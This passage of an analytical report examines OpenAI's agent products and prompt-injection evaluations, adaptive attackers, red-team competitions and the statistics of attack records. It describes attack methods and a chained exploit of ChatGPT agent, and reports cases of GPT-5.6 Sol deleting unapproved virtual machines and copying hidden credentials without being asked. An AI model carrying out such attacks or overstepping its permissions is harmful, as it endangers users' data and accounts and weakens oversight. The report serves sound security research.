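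According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers could only get a model to produce a particular phrase or make a single wrong move. This one could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the fix. It would have been useful to know how often the new attacks worked on the old agent and how often they worked on the retrained one. The most informative number would be how often attacks worked on the retrained agent after the attacker had practised against it. OpenAI almost certainly had something close to these numbers, because it can't train the attacker without scoring its attempts. Without the numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the fix cut the success rate from 60% to 1% or from 60% to 40%.

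The post is good evidence that OpenAI was looking hard for weaknesses and could release a fix when it found one. It also means people had been using a seriously vulnerable agent in their own browsers, probably since launch day. If no criminal found the weakness before OpenAI did, Atlas would have had a clean record for those two months despite it.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It advised users to keep the agent logged out where they could, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A hidden instruction is harder to mistake for part of the task when the request is narrow.

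### Instant Checkout

OpenAI based its case for the safety of Instant Checkout, the feature for buying products inside a chat, on how the product worked. The user had to approve each order, and ChatGPT paid with a token that replaced the card details and was valid only for a set amount and a particular merchant.

Evidence from design has an advantage over a test score. If a payment token works at only one shop and for at most $40, nobody can use it to send $400 to a different shop, even if they trick the model. Nobody needs to watch a year of purchases to know this, provided the payment company has implemented the limit correctly. But the limit doesn't help when the user approves the wrong purchase. A misleading product page might get the model to recommend an overpriced phone charger, and if the user approved it, the payment would go through.

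A track record could have shown how often that sort of thing happens, but Instant Checkout had little time to build one. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026, a little over five months after launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that Instant Checkout was moving to apps, "where purchases can happen more seamlessly", while OpenAI concentrated on search and product discovery. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* explains that merchants could build an app inside ChatGPT or have shoppers sent to their own websites.

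The reasons were commercial. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that hardly any merchants had signed up and that users looked products up without buying them. Walmart found that its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was three times lower when checkout happened inside ChatGPT than when it happened on Walmart's own site, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI also said that the new approach would give merchants more control, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*.

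So the withdrawal isn't evidence that letting ChatGPT pay for things had proved dangerous. The five months of payments, even if they were all safe, are also weak evidence of safety, because few people bought anything and fraudsters therefore had little to target.

### Lockdown Mode and the "Elevated Risk" labels

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that lets customers take permissions away from ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said it was for people who face serious attackers, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it first on business, education and healthcare plans and extended it to personal accounts in June.

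Lockdown Mode cuts off routes by which stolen data could leave, so it doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. For example, browsing works only on saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. With live requests, an attacker could get the agent to load a web address containing the user's secrets, then read them when the request arrived. A hidden instruction in a saved page could still cause a false summary, but using it to send data out would be much harder.

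Lockdown Mode limits or turns off features including Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. OpenAI said it disables some features entirely where it can't give strong guarantees that data will stay safe. A year after Operator, then, OpenAI's protections for agents still made harm less likely without ruling it out. Customers who needed stronger protection had to give up some or all of what the agent could do.

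Some customers can't work without their apps, so Lockdown Mode lets administrators allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, while the rest stays locked. Each exception weakens the protection. OpenAI also said that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, so it presumably did little for the typical person who gives an agent access to their inbox.

For all other users, OpenAI put "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex whose risks the industry had not yet fully addressed. For instance, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of what might go wrong. According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the company's standard warranties for generally available services do not cover labelled features.

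OpenAI said it would remove a label once it determined that security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Its help page says only that OpenAI may remove the label once the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Neither version mentions an absence of incidents. Taken literally, the first requires an advance in security, so a year without trouble wouldn't be enough to drop a label. But OpenAI didn't name a test or score that would be sufficient, or an outsider who would check. If it removed a label, customers couldn't tell from these statements whether the defences had improved or OpenAI had grown more comfortable with the risks.

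### ChatGPT Work and the attacks on its model

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT Work included plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it was about usefulness. A marketing executive at the software company Zapier used Work to review thousands of sales leads a month. OpenAI's finance team cut its month-end work from days to hours, and nearly every team at OpenAI was using Work or Codex. On safety, OpenAI described the controls it had built, such as automatic review of important actions, but didn't report how well they performed in tests.

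OpenAI published the test results the same day in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6, the model that powers Work, comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI put newer versions of Sol and Luna into ordinary ChatGPT in August, but a second card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), confirms that Work kept the July versions. The July results therefore apply to Work at its launch and for at least the following month.

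OpenAI tested prompt injections by several routes, and the table shows how often they succeeded. For the first two rows, OpenAI published the share of attacks that the model resisted, which the table converts into the share that succeeded. The figures in the last row come from TechRepublic.

| Route and type of attack | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
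| Stronger versions, through search and function calls | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| New attacks by an automated attacker, through tools and outside content | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

The connector result is a big improvement on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025 that failed 35% of the same test. The card also fills a gap that OpenAI had left with ChatGPT agent. But the test consists of attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and several models in a row have scored close to 100% on it. It can confirm that an old weakness hasn't come back, but it's no longer much use for finding new ones.

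The second row suggests as much. Its attacks are stronger but take largely the same form, and about one in eleven succeeded against Sol, compared with three in ten against GPT-5.4. OpenAI gives no score on this test for GPT-5.5, Sol's immediate predecessor, and doesn't state how many attacks either of the first two tests contained.

For the third row OpenAI used GPT-Red, a successor to the attacker from the Atlas post. It trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing the original task. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives some evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that had played no part in its training, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked a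 vending machine in OpenAI's office that an AI agent was running. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

A failure rate under 4% against such an attacker is impressive, but somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI measured the results in held-out environments, which addresses the concern that the model had memorised particular scenarios. The results don't show how the model would cope with an attacker whose methods differ from GPT-Red's.

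OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red gave more prominence to another figure, Sol's 0.05% failure rate on direct injections, in which the person typing into the chat tries to get round the rules set by OpenAI or a developer. GPT-Red succeeded about 75 times as often, at 3.77%, with indirect injections, such as hidden text in a delivery notice. That is a rate per attempt, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* pointed out that a sizable number of attacks would get through if someone made hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI added both sets of GPT-Red results to the card on 3 August, 25 days after Work went on sale.

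### Virtual machines that nobody had named

GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on some tests that involved no attacker. Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and in 93% of cases overall, compared with 94%. Those gaps may be noise. OpenAI also tested whether the model could finish a task without overwriting changes the user had made to the files in the meantime. Sol failed 17% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI designs these cases to provoke failures, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary work.

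OpenAI gave a partial explanation for the overwriting. It used to give its models extra instructions to be careful with users' data. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions and tried to train the caution into the model, because it wanted the agent to work more independently. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 44% on completing a difficult task without unwanted overwriting, but Sol was a little worse at avoiding the overwriting.

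OpenAI tried to forecast how Sol would behave in use. It took records of its own staff working with coding agents, cut each record off partway through, and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from that point. Running them on real files would have been risky, so another model simulated the computer's responses. To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed Sol real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the difference.

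A monitor then rated the results for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real work for OpenAI staff, so the simulation seems to have got the direction right. OpenAI called the absolute rates low. It never saw Sol reach level 4, which it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

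The card includes summaries of real cases. One user had given Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a remote server. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some of the user's work might be gone. In another case, a user had asked Sol to keep a job going, but the job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Without being asked to, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to the machine running the job.

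No injection score would have predicted either case, since nobody was attacking the agent. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to overeagerness, meaning that the model tends to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and had noticed that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse. Persistence was also a large part of what OpenAI was selling, because the agent was meant to keep working while the customer was away.

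OpenAI advised people who use GPT-5.6 as a coding agent to supervise its work, particularly on long tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with its launch post for Work, published the same day. However, the advice was about coding, and OpenAI cautioned that results from its own staff don't directly measure safety for customers. Its engineers often run the model at its highest effort and give it access to powerful systems. An agent making slides for a marketing team would have fewer virtual machines it could delete by mistake. But Work uses the technology behind Codex and can move files on the customer's computer, so it could plausibly make a milder version of the same mistake.

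Other results in the card were more encouraging. When OpenAI ran a similar simulation on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it predicted that Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent what work it had completed. Sol also tended to state planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning, which should make them easier for a monitor to catch.

This kind of forecast fits iterative deployment well. OpenAI used records of people working with one model to predict the faults of the next, checked the prediction against what its staff then experienced, and published an unfavourable result. It still released Work with the fault present. That may have been reasonable, since low rates and an extra reviewing model could make the risk acceptable. But the launch post doesn't report what share of bad actions the reviewing model catches. The card's section on injections has no separate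 score for attacks on an agent clicking through desktop programs, or on one that starts by itself when a message arrives.

### The evidence by product

The table covers OpenAI's launch documents and the later posts about the same products.

| Expansion | Kind of evidence | Figures published | Figures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Tests of known attacks, of a monitor and of the model's own mistakes | Attack success in 31 scenarios; the monitor's catch rate; error and confirmation rates | How often users spot a mistake when the agent asks them to confirm |
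| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Similar tests of the model, and red-teaming by outside security firms | Injection scores for two kinds of browser; confirmation rates | Number of examples; scores for connectors and the terminal; the monitors' catch rate |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Design: approval of each order and limited payment tokens | Commercial results only | Fraud and mistaken purchases |
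| Agent mode in Atlas, October 2025 | Prohibitions, a warning and a claim about effort; in December, an account of automated attacks and a fix | "Thousands of hours" of red-teaming | Any injection score for the user's logged-in browser; attack success before and after the fix |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Tests of the model, a simulation based on staff use, monitoring of staff use, and descriptions of controls | Injection scores by route; confirmation and overwriting scores | The catch rate of the automatic review; injection scores for desktop programs and self-starting tasks; the rate of unauthorised actions among customers |

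## Do lower attack success rates in tests mean safer agents in use?

By July 2026, known attacks through connected apps had almost stopped working on the model behind ChatGPT Work. This is progress, but users can't tell from test scores how much harm to expect, because the scores depend heavily on how skilled the test's attacker was. The scores also don't measure how many attacks an agent faces in use or how much damage each successful attack does, both of which tend to increase with new permissions.

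### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test, such as OpenAI's 31 scenarios for Operator, reuses attacks that worked on earlier models. If the developer has also trained the new model on those attacks or similar ones, the success rate will fall even if the model has only learned to recognise them and is still vulnerable to new attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work. People wrote some of the attacks, and programs generated others by proposing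 an attack, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. The success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

One of the 12 defenses, MetaSecAlign, was a model trained to resist existing injections. Its developers had tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which agents handle work such as email, travel and banking. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, which checks incoming text for injections, held up better than the other filters, but 71% of the adaptive attacks still got through.

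These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter, their program could see how confident the filter was after each try. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker without most of those advantages. This attacker had a small budget, didn't know which defence it faced, and learned only whether an injection had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. That is far below 71%, so depriving attackers of information does help, but it did not stop them.

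Some of the defences Ma and colleagues tested withstood attack, especially those that restrict what the agent may do and so don't depend on recognising a malicious sentence. But many either failed or made the agent considerably less useful.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's setup.

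Adaptive tests can also mislead. If an automated attacker never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, and its failure may reveal little about the defence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a different defence, handles this problem well. It tried an adaptive attacker, which got no useful signal, and therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in many adaptive attackers at once. The security company Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025 with OpenAI among the sponsors, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for instance by leaking a patient's records or making a forbidden purchase. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants produced every targeted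 kind of violation on every model.

Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. An agent that reads email and webpages is therefore exposed to the more successful kind.

The organisers built 44 simulated deployments with simulated tools, so the results leave out the monitors and confirmations that a company might add to its own agent. They also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the targeted violations, depending on the model, and with ten queries they produced nearly all of them on most models. Attackers starting from scratch would do worse, but attackers who can copy what already works might not.

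*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, with stricter rules. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lower rates are not evidence of progress since 2025, because the scenarios and the definition of success had both changed.

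A seventeenfold gap in attack success rates between models in the same competition is more informative, and it should matter to someone choosing a model for an agent. But successful attacks on each model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so even the better models kept failing as the attacks continued.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. That is reasonable for attackers with less information, but a more skilled attacker could exceed the bound. OpenAI's GPT-Red far outdid human red-teamers against GPT-5.1 in a copy of this competition, where only the attacker had improved.

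### The same model against a better attacker

In Nasr and colleagues' study, people still did better than programs. The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in one set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. GPT-Red's result suggests that by mid-2026 the best programs had overtaken people, at least in some settings.

The newest evidence is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers had up to 16 copies of a model work on an attack together, sharing notes and looking at each other's best attempts. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attackers tried to make an agent take one action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make the agent record vital signs in a health tracker.

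Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attacks from three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries each. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. If Google had used only the weaker attackers, it would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so their results don't give the failure rate of a finished product. The attackers' goals were also harmless. An attack that gets a model to log a blood pressure reading might not get it to email someone's passwords to a stranger. The team chose these goals deliberately, to test whether the model follows the right person's instructions rather than whether it recognises harmful ones, and notes that a series of innocent-looking steps can add up to something harmful.

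Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differ on how much it improved over earlier models. OpenAI reported that Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection test as its best model from four months earlier. But an outside benchmark from Gray Swan shows almost no improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.5. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The rate for Anthropic's own Opus 5 was 2.0%.

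Anthropic had an interest in publishing that comparison, and OpenAI's sixfold figure is for instructions typed into the chat, which is a different problem. Even so, the most natural explanation is that training against GPT-Red helped most with attacks resembling GPT-Red's. That would fit the work of Nasr and colleagues, who found that training against fixed attacks gave little protection. They noted that in image recognition, generating fresh attacks during training had worked better, though only for the kinds of attack included. OpenAI's method resembles this second approach. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that GPT-Red has had less training on settings that involve images and on attacks spread over several turns. An agent that works by looking at a screen for hours is likely to meet both.

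### What CAISI found in ChatGPT agent

In the studies so far, researchers attacked models in simulations. In July 2025 CAISI attacked a product that people were using.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that testing before launch had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes them as traditional software vulnerabilities, the kind that can exist in any program. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections.

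On further analysis, CAISI found that it could get around those protections by combining the two flaws with an agent hijack, its term for a prompt injection that takes over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. If a user had signed in to their email and a shop so that the agent could run errands, the attacker might have been able to use both accounts. CAISI had used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws.

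CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day of the report. That is impressively fast, and good evidence that outside testing of a released product can make it safer. But the flaws were already in a product on sale, and in its account OpenAI doesn't say how long they had been there or whether it checked if anyone else had used them. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of trials behind the 50% figure.

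No one could have predicted this attack from the injection scores in the system card. Those tests measured whether the model would follow hostile text. A complete list of the software's flaws would not have been enough either, since CAISI had dismissed the flaws when it looked at them alone. The danger came from combining the flaws with hostile text. Each added permission gives attackers more pieces to combine, so a company that tests the pieces separately can get reassuring results for all of them and still have a product that someone can take over.

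### One per cent, a hundred times

A company might test its agent against a good adaptive attacker and reduce the attacker's success rate to 1%. That figure is realistic, since Anthropic reported about that rate for one of its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time an agent meets one, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is:

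1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Halving the success rate to 0.5% only lowers that chance to about 39%. An encounter here means the agent reads an attack, so 100 encounters might take many years for one careful user or a few minutes across all users of a popular product.

In practice, attempts are seldom independent, and published results for repeated attacks show how much this matters. The table uses the figures from CAISI and Schneier, along with results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface from VentureBeat. The last column gives the rate the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

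| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five attack goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

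Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success in every row, though by less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely facing a hard one.

An extreme case shows the effect of correlation. Suppose one attack in a hundred always works on a certain model and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks one attack at random and sends it a hundred times has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, while someone who picks at random each time again has a 63% chance.

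Correlation doesn't reduce the average number of successful attacks, however. A hundred encounters, each with a 1% chance of success, still produce one success on average. If a thousand users receive the same malicious email and the outcomes are strongly correlated, the attack will most likely fail on all of them, but there is a small chance that it works on all of them. The company would probably see no successful attacks for a long time, even though the expected harm was no lower.

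Layered safeguards reduce the average attack success rate, as long as they catch some of the attacks that the model misses. If a monitor independently stops nine in ten of the attacks that fool the model, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 100 encounters drops from 63% to under 10%.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding setting from 7.03% to 2.09%, or by about 70%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting, they cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, or by a little over a quarter. The comparison is loose because the two models worked in different settings, but it fits the worry that safeguards help less against an attacker who can keep trying.

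### Success rate, attempts and damage

The expected harm from prompt injection over some period is roughly the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts the agent encounters and the average damage per success. Most published tests measure only the success rate.

For example, the first version of an agent that tidies an inbox might read and summarise email when the user asks. In the second version, the company has halved the attack success rate, but the agent now starts whenever a message arrives and can send replies. It therefore reads more hostile emails, and each successful attack can do more damage. The figures below are invented.

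| | Reads when asked | Starts by itself and can send |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks met in a year | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1% |
| Average damage per success | $50 | $200 |
| Expected damage in a year | $20 | $120 |

The second agent has the better test score but causes six times as much expected damage. If a company halves the attack success rate, expected harm still rises when the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per successful attack more than doubles. The lower success rate would therefore be a bad argument for calling the new agent safer. The company may still have been right to add the permission, since a user might happily accept another $100 of expected loss for an assistant that saves an hour a day.

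In its post on strengthening Atlas, OpenAI acknowledged that a browser agent may meet hostile instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area", including attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents. It added that a successful attack could in theory have effects as broad as what the user can do in the browser.

The attack success rate can also change with how people use an agent. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how precisely they specified the action, and attacks worked much more often when users let the content the agent found determine the action. This supports OpenAI's advice to avoid broad prompts, but people want long-running agents largely so that they can give broad instructions. A company that tests an agent on precise requests and then sells it for vague ones will underestimate how often attacks succeed in use.

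A single average also doesn't show which attacks succeed. CAISI tried five malicious goals on the same model, from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often than the 57% average for some goals and far less often for others. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked and had serious consequences. A better measure is therefore the expected harm from each kind of attack, added together. If a new model stops nearly all the harmless emails but runs just as many malicious programs, its average score will improve even though its users are hardly any safer.

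### What lower rates are worth

OpenAI and its defenders can reasonably reply that lower success rates discourage attacks. An attacker whose success rate falls by half has to make twice as many attempts for the same reward, and at some point a carefully prepared attack is no longer worth the effort. Commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) agrees that training by the leading laboratories seems to have made prompt injections much harder to carry out. He still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

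The extra cost matters little to an attacker who can send a million emails almost for free, but it matters more if success requires an expensive model. Kurakin and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Attacks by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with 13% for attacks by Argon itself. An attacker who wanted the higher rate would have needed Google's newest model, and Google could watch for that kind of use. This protection will last only until freely available models catch up, unless defences improve as quickly.

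A large drop in attack success rates can also outweigh the risk from much wider access. If OpenAI cut Sol's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark from 20.0% to Opus 5's 2.0%, the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per successful attack would have to grow more than tenfold before users were worse off, provided the benchmark reflected the attacks they met. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also resisted attack in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Results like these are the best reason to think success rates could fall faster than permissions widen.

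OpenAI's internal attacker can also read the defending model's reasoning, and Kurakin and colleagues measured how much such access helps. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 27% of scenarios without access to the defender's reasoning and 39% with it. Against Argon, access raised its success rate from 0% to 8%. But Argon did better as an attacker even without access, succeeding in 66% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13% against another copy of itself. A company should find many weaknesses before outside attackers do if it keeps its own attacker up to date, but probably won't if it relies on privileged access to make up for an older one.

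Monitoring may also catch attackers while they are developing their attacks. The UK AI Security Institute spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with account bans switched off. According to OpenAI, by the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack set off many warnings, and an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. Someone developing a prompt injection on their own ChatGPT account could also be flagged and banned before finishing.

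Attackers could instead practise on another company's model, but this works only in some cases. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model that anyone can download and practise on in private, never worked on Opus 4.5.

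Tests of the model alone leave out the product's other defences, as OpenAI noted of ChatGPT agent's scores. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with Google's additional defences switched on, using GLM-5.3 to attack the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. With those defences off, it had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios, but it had up to 150 tries and its goals were mostly harmless, so the extra defences probably account for only part of the difference.

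## How much can a record without harm show?

A record of real use covers the whole product, including its monitors and confirmations, on tasks and websites that no tester chose. If millions of people have used an agent for a year and nobody has reported a theft, many will reasonably find that more convincing than a score on 31 scenarios. How convincing it should be depends on how many sessions contained an attack and how many successful attacks anyone would have noticed, neither of which can be learned from a count of users.

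### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

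*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tasks and 0.1% after 3,000.

The "95%" means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how hard the test would have been for an unreliable system to pass. It isn't the probability that the system is reliable. To get that probability, you have to start with some belief about the system and update it using the record.

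The email test mentioned earlier illustrates the rule. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak its secrets. All 6,000 attempts failed, so the bound on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. If each person's attempts tended to succeed or fail together, *n* is closer to 2,000 and the bound is 0.15%, which is still very low.

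Irarrázaval's assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attacks succeeded against the same model when it worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards. Irarrázaval had given his assistant written rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email, and it faced different attackers. A clean record therefore gives a bound only for one set-up facing one group of attackers, and the same model can do far worse if either changes.

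Irarrázaval also had two advantages over a company watching its customers. He knew that people were attacking his assistant, and he knew which secret to look for.

### Attacks met and harms noticed

In ordinary use most sessions contain no attack, and some successful attacks go unnoticed. Let *N* be the number of sessions, *e* the share in which the agent meets an attack, *s* the share of those attacks that succeed, and *d* the share of successes that someone detects and traces to the agent. The expected number of detected harms is *N*·*e*·*s*·*d*. A clean record makes it implausible that this number is above 3, so:

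*s* ≤ 3/(*N*·*e*·*d*)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Sessions without a detected harm | Share that met an attack | Share of successes detected | Upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | All | 0.0003% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | All | 3% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | None |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 3% |

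In the third row, a million sessions contain 100 attacks, and each successful attack has a 10% chance of being noticed. The record is then equivalent to only 10 fully observed attacks, which gives 3/10, or 30%. As a check, if 30 of the 100 attacks had succeeded, the chance that all 30 went unnoticed would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. In the fourth row, even if every attack had succeeded, there would be a 37% chance that nobody had noticed any of them.

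A company can therefore gain as much from detecting ten times as many harms as from having ten times as many users, probably at less risk to the users. If it has no estimate of *e* and *d*, it can't calculate a bound, however many sessions it has logged.

An average detection rate can also mislead. The injected resignation letter in OpenAI's Atlas example would be noticed quickly because the chief executive would reply, but a password-reset email forwarded to a stranger might never be traced to the agent. If a tenth of attacks are of the first kind, and people notice all of them but none of the others, the overall detection rate is 10% and the formula again gives 30%. That bound applies only to the first kind, however, and there is no bound for the second, which a thief would choose.

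The assumption that attacks are independent is also weak, because criminals send the same email to many people. Suppose the 100 attacks were 10 campaigns of 10 identical emails, and each campaign either fooled the agent every time or never did. There are then only 10 independent trials, but a successful campaign harms 10 people, and the chance that at least one of those harms comes to light is 65%. An exact calculation gives a bound of about 40%, compared with 30% for separate attacks. Correlation raises the bound more when detection is good, because the extra victims then add little to the chance of noticing.

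### From even odds to 71%

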